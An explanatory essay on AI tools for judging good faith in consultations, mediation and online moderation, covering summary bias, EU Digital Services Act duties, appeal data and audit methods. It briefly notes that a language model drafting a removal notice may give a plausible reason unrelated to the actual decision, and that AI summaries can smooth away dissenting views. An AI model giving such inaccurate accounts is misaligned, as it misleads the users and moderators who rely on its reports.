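An AI summary can leave out someone's view without anyone accusing them of bad faith. Asked about a proposed speed limit of 20, a resident might write, "Support 20 near schools. Against elsewhere. Buses already late." A model could turn this into "Residents broadly support safer streets but have some concerns about transport." The summary sounds balanced, but it omits that she supports the limit only near schools and opposes it elsewhere because buses are already late.

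*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries systematically under-represented minority views. Using another general-purpose model to check a summary is a weak safeguard, because such models' ratings never correlated with people's ratings above 0.4. A small model trained on human ratings reached about 0.48.

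Larger consultations may need several rounds of summarising. Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical consultation with 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables, in which the system combines the tables' statements in two further stages. If an unusual point had an 80% chance of surviving each of the three stages, it would have only a 51% chance of reaching the final statement (0.8³). But working in stages also lets people inspect the statements along the way, and *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that summarising in stages reduced a bias linked to where a speech came in the debate.

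Organisers can test for smoothing by adapting the earlier audit of one message in several versions. They add a terse, a fluent and a learner's version of a comment to the same set of comments, one at a time, and check whether each summary includes the comment's condition or objection. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* includes a prompt that could help prepare the test, written to have a model put a complaint into a standard style while preserving every fact and the strength of every claim.

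The riskiest design is to have a model remove comments that look like sabotage before summarizing the rest, because it may mistake a blunt objection for sabotage and remove it without anyone noticing. Limiting each person to the same number of comments and publishing every comment beside the summary would reduce the damage from sabotage without anyone having to judge motives.

### One dispute through two tools

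Maya and Tom are separating and need to agree on a price for their flat. Their draft agreement mentions a surveyor's valuation, but Maya has sent only an estate agent's estimate. Tom has asked "Which valuation?" three times.

One tool sends the mediator an alert that reads "Tom appears to be stalling (0.83)." If one in ten people who repeat a request like this are stalling, and the tool has the same error rates as ChatGPT in the Maryland study, only 36% of its alerts would be correct. Even after a correct alert, the mediator would still have to work out what to do next.

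The other tool drafts two messages for the mediator to approve:

- To Maya: "Please send the surveyor's valuation by Friday, or tell me that you do not have it."
- To Tom: "Please reply within three days of receiving the valuation. Do you accept the figure? If not, what figure do you propose?"

| What is really happening | After the insincerity label | After the specific request |
|---|---|---|
| Tom wants to see the surveyor's figure | The mediator presses an honest person | Maya sends it and Tom can answer |
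| Tom wants to delay the sale | The mediator is right to be suspicious but has no next step | Tom has to name a figure or miss a deadline |
| Maya is hiding the valuation | The mediator suspects the wrong person | Maya has to send it, say she doesn't have it or miss a deadline |

The second tool also includes a question for Maya, whom the first tool did not assess. If Tom does want to delay, he could ask for another document once the valuation arrives, so the mediator should ask both of them at the start to list everything they need. If he misses the deadline, the mediator can ask why before treating it as a refusal, since he may have counted only working days.

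The wording of a mediator's messages matters too. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the AI's messages served about three purposes on average, and the human mediators' about one. In one message, the AI asked both sides to choose between two deals that each combined a refund, the reviews and other terms. Someone who reads literally or in a second language may answer only part of such a message and appear to be avoiding the rest. In the message to Maya, the mediator makes one request and tells her what to do if she can't meet it. The message to Tom contains two questions, so the mediator could hold back the second until he has answered the first.

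## Explaining decisions, hearing appeals and auditing the system

When a forum removes someone's comment, its explanation should be as specific as the mediator's message to Maya. The commenter needs to know which words caused the problem, which rule the moderators applied and what part AI played, and needs a way to supply context the moderators didn't have.

Suppose the user in the speed-limit thread asks for a source a third time and loses the comment. One forum sends this notice:

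"We removed your comment because you were arguing in bad faith."

Another forum sends this one:

"We removed your comment 'Do you have a source for that?', posted at 15:20. Another member had linked to the study at 14:10, and a moderator had then asked you not to request it again. Rule 4 bars repeating a question after someone has answered it. Software flagged the thread, and a moderator read it and made the decision. You can still post here. If the link did not answer your question, you can reply and tell us what was missing, and a different moderator will read your reply."

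An honest person can do little to contest the first notice, because nobody can prove that they were sincere. They can answer the second by writing that the link is behind a paywall, which a moderator can check by clicking on it. A sealion learns from the second notice only that he must stop repeating the question.

The notice has to tell the author accurately whether software found the thread, recommended the removal or carried it out. If a language model drafts the notice, a moderator should check it, since the model may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. A simple program can confirm that any words the notice quotes appear in the thread.

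### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes much of this a legal duty for services offered to people in the EU, wherever the operator is. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store what users post, and does not exempt small ones. An operator that restricts a post or account because a post is illegal or breaks its terms must give the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. This duty applies only if the operator has the user's electronic contact details. The first forum's notice would probably not meet the requirement, because it contains no facts.

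Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Platforms can't leave decisions on these complaints entirely to software, and qualified staff must supervise them. This rule doesn't apply to the original decision, which software can make alone. Even for complaints, according to an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2024), the wording seems to let staff supervise the process without examining every case.

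If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, free or for a nominal fee. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform. A user who loses doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless the body finds that they "manifestly acted in bad faith".

Under Article 23 of the Act, after a warning, platforms must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. They must consider how many such items there were, what share of the person's activity they made up, how serious the misuse was, and the person's intention "where it is possible to identify it".

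Polite, repeated questions are rarely illegal, so Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives a platform no grounds to suspend someone for sealioning in a thread. The platform would have to rely on its own rules and give the user reasons and a hearing. But a user who kept filing baseless complaints could lose access to the complaints system.

| Action | Reasons required (Article 17) | Right to complain (Article 20) |
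|---|---|---|
| Private note | No | No |
| Flag that only moderators see | No | No |
| Public "bad faith" label | Probably not, unless it makes the comment less visible | Probably not, with the same exception |
| Lower ranking for breaking a rule | Yes | Yes, on platforms above the size limit |
| Removal | Yes | Yes, on platforms above the size limit |
| Suspension or ban | Yes | Yes, on platforms above the size limit |

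The rules are hardest to enforce when a platform ranks a user's content lower, because, as Leerssen explains in *An end to shadow banning?*, the people affected may be unable to detect it. The six-month period for filing a complaint starts only when the platform informs the user of the decision.

A platform's duty to explain a lower ranking also depends on the reason for it. If the platform's terms ban bad-faith replies and it demotes one for breaking that rule, Article 17 applies. If the bad-faith score is only one of many ranking signals, the platform may only have to give a general explanation of the main factors in its terms, as Article 27 requires. A platform could try to avoid sending notices by describing a penalty as ordinary ranking.

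Articles 20 to 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act don't apply to small firms, which EU law generally defines as having fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A newspaper's comment section may also be exempt from these articles if it is only a minor part of the site, though the newspaper, as a hosting service, would probably still have to give reasons for restricting comments. The Act covers services "normally provided for remuneration", so it may not cover a hobby forum that makes no money at all.

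People targeted by bad-faith arguments have weaker rights than those accused of making them. People who report illegal content can complain if a platform rejects their report, but someone pestered with polite, insincere questions ("sealioning") usually has nothing illegal to report. A forum can choose to let the target appeal too.

### Appeals with no room for an explanation

In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that people appealing moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram could neither explain why they were appealing nor provide evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. On November 30, 2026, the Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal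 content* that these promises were legally binding and that Meta had four months to carry them out.

The text box could matter more to someone accused of bad faith than any improvement in the model, because often only that person knows the missing fact, but somebody has to read what they write. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored tracks online censorship, wants Meta to explain who will review the evidence and how much of that work it will automate. Her organisation has documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year, and account holders say their attempts to get redress under the Act have largely failed. People who got their accounts back quickly had less reason to contact her, so the reports don't show how often appeals fail.

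### Two sets of recommendations

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 1, 2026) invites evidence for an inquiry into how companies should use language models to moderate. The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions and has had confidential access to the company's new AI system. It sees possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, and better moderation in languages with little training data. It warns of bias, invented output ("hallucination"), failures in a crisis, and difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

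Sarcasm is a particular problem for judging good faith, since the Maryland prompt listed it as a sign of bad faith. A model might mistake a joke for a sincere but hostile remark, or recognise the sarcasm and count it against the writer anyway. The inquiry also covers how to route difficult cases to people, handle appeals and audit such systems, but the Board hasn't yet published its findings.

In July 2026, York and McSherry published eight recommendations for the digital rights group EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Six are mainly for companies:

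- use automation to help human moderators, not replace them
- tell users when and how automation affects decisions
- audit systems regularly for bias, especially in languages with little training data and against marginalised groups
- let users appeal and provide context, and have human moderators decide promptly
- assess the effects on human rights and publish the results
- hold outside suppliers to the same standards

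The other two ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular expression. EFF also wants a person to decide appeals, which is more than the Digital Services Act requires. That seems right for accusations of bad faith, because a second run of the same model will often repeat the first run's mistake, while a person can ask the user a question.

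EFF also cites leaked Meta documents, according to which the systems for finding terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This could mean that 77% of the deletions were wrong, which would describe precision, or that the systems deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, which would be the false positive rate. Anyone who publishes an audit needs to say which of the two they measured.

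### How Wikipedia editors can audit a model

Users usually report a model's errors one at a time, and its developers can dismiss each one as bad luck. Halfaker and Geiger therefore called for structured ways to report and dispute a model's predictions. *ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes a web tool that lets Wikipedia editors check whether a single mistake is part of a pattern. The tool covers the model that detects damaging edits, not the good-faith model.

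An editor chooses a set of edits, such as those by newcomers, and the tool narrows it to cases where the model and the community disagreed. "Unexpected consensus" means that the model predicted damage but nobody undid the edit within a year, and "unexpected reverts" are the opposite. The editor inspects each edit and decides whether they would have undone it. They can then review a summary and discuss it with the developers. Repeating the process for edits by experienced editors shows whether the model misjudges newcomers more often.

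The tool draws on 35.6 million edits from 2019, each with the score the model gave it at the time. Levonian and colleagues describe the design and their plans to interview editors but report no audit results, so how well the tool works in practice is still unknown.

Auditing only the cases where the model and the community disagree finds errors quickly, but it misses the errors they share. If patrollers undo a newcomer's harmless edit because the model flagged it, the two agree, so auditors never see the edit. A forum that used the same method would miss honest comments that moderators removed after a flag, so it would also need to audit a random sample that includes cases of agreement.

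### A running audit for a forum

1. Draw random samples of flagged and unflagged comments from the past month, including any that moderators removed.
2. Have at least three people review each comment with its thread. Hide the score, the author's name and the moderators' decision. The reviewers should include autistic people and people who write in a second language.
3. Ask them to point to an answer that the commenter ignored. If they can't find one, count the comment as good faith.
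4. Calculate false positive rates for the whole forum and for separate groups, with confidence intervals.
5. Compare the results with the outcomes of appeals.
6. Repeat the audit after every change to the model, prompt or threshold, and at regular intervals in between.

Suppose a forum has 10,000 comments in a month and its system flags 600 of them. These results are made up.

| | Comments | Reviewed | Good faith | Bad faith |
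|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| Unflagged | 9,400 | 400 | 392 | 8 |

Each reviewed comment represents 3 flagged comments or 23.5 unflagged ones. The forum therefore had about 330 good-faith comments with a flag (110 × 3) and 9,212 without one (392 × 23.5), so the false positive rate is

330 / (330 + 9,212) ≈ 3.5%

The raw counts would give 110 / 502, or 22%, because the sample has a much larger share of flagged comments than the forum does.

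Recall is 270 / (270 + 188), or about 59%, but this figure depends on only eight missed comments. Allowing for chance in the unflagged sample alone, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 74%. An audit that looked only at flagged comments couldn't estimate either rate.

To compare groups, the auditors draw extra random comments from each group, one per person, and keep those the reviewers judge to be in good faith.

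| Honest comments by | Reviewed | Flagged | False positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established members | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 1.6% to 5.6% |
| Newcomers | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 5.4% to 11.6% |
| Members who say they are learning English | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 2.6% to 19.9% |

The system clearly treats newcomers worse, by somewhere between 1 and 9 percentage points. The result for people learning English could mean anything from no disadvantage to a severe one, so the auditors need more comments before drawing a conclusion. Comparing autistic and non-autistic writers requires the separate test with volunteers described earlier.

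For retests, the forum should keep a private set of reviewed comments and run the old and new versions of the system on all of them. Auditors should compare which comments each version flags, as well as the error rates. If both versions flag 12 of 300 honest comments but have only two of those in common, the new version wrongly flags ten people whom the old one did not, and the auditors should look at who they are. In *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Oversight Board likewise recommends that companies continually test their systems on the users most at risk, with special care when they introduce new models. The test has to cover the whole process up to the label the moderator sees, since the fault on Finnish Wikipedia was in the thresholds, not the model. A forum that buys its system should also require the supplier to announce updates.

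### Why reversal rates mislead

Platforms publish a great deal of data on appeals. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for very large platforms in the second half of 2025, but the figures are self-reported and come mostly from TikTok, Meta and Google. The published figures cover every kind of violation and don't isolate judgments of good faith.

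The approval rate also depends on which appeals are counted. Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows that Tumblr approved 43% of the appeals it received in the first half of 2025. But 19% were duplicates, and without them the rate is 52%.

Figures from outside bodies need the same care. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, made more than 10,000 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 and could review the content in nearly 3,000 of them. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. In an earlier period, it ruled for users in over three-quarters of its decisions, but RTÉ reported that about two-thirds of those rulings were "default decisions", made without a review of the content. Only about a quarter of all its decisions in that period were therefore rulings for the user after a review.

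Even a carefully calculated reversal rate covers only people who appeal. In a made-up example, a forum restricts 1,000 people, and its reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Restricted | Wrongly restricted | Wronged people who appeal | Others who appeal | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established members | 400 | 100 (25%) | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Newcomers | 600 | 300 (50%) | 15 | 15 | 50% |

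The forum is twice as likely to be wrong about newcomers as about established members, but the reversal rates suggest the opposite. Only 55 of the 400 people it wrongly restricted get the decision reversed. Others may not have noticed the restriction or may have found it hard to write an appeal, and some will have left.

A low reversal rate can also mean that the people hearing appeals tend to defer to the first decision. The audit guards against both problems if reviewers also check restrictions that nobody appealed. Appeals still help show what went wrong, so moderators should record the reason for each reversal. If several people say a link was broken, the forum can have its software check links before anyone sends a warning.

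### What a small volunteer forum can afford

If each review takes two minutes, three people who each read 600 comments a month need 60 hours in total, plus any time spent comparing groups. Few volunteer forums have that much time. Two people who each read 50 flagged and 100 unflagged comments every three months would need ten hours in total each time. If half of the 50 flags turned out to be wrong, the true share of wrong flags would probably be between 37% and 63%. That estimate is precise enough to rule out automatic removal, but the sample is too small to reveal unfair treatment of any one group.

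A forum that can't afford the group comparison should use the system only to decide which threads to read first, or not at all. Forums with similar rules could share the cost of a test set, though each would still need to check a sample of its own comments.

A moderator can write a clear notice in a minute or two by filling in a template with the quoted words, the rule and the earlier answer, which the moderator has to find anyway to act fairly. Appeals take more time, and a sealion may enjoy filing them, so the forum can allow only one per decision. It can also, as Article 23 provides, stop accepting appeals from someone who keeps filing baseless ones after a warning. A second moderator should hear each appeal. If a forum has only one, a moderator from another forum could read the thread.
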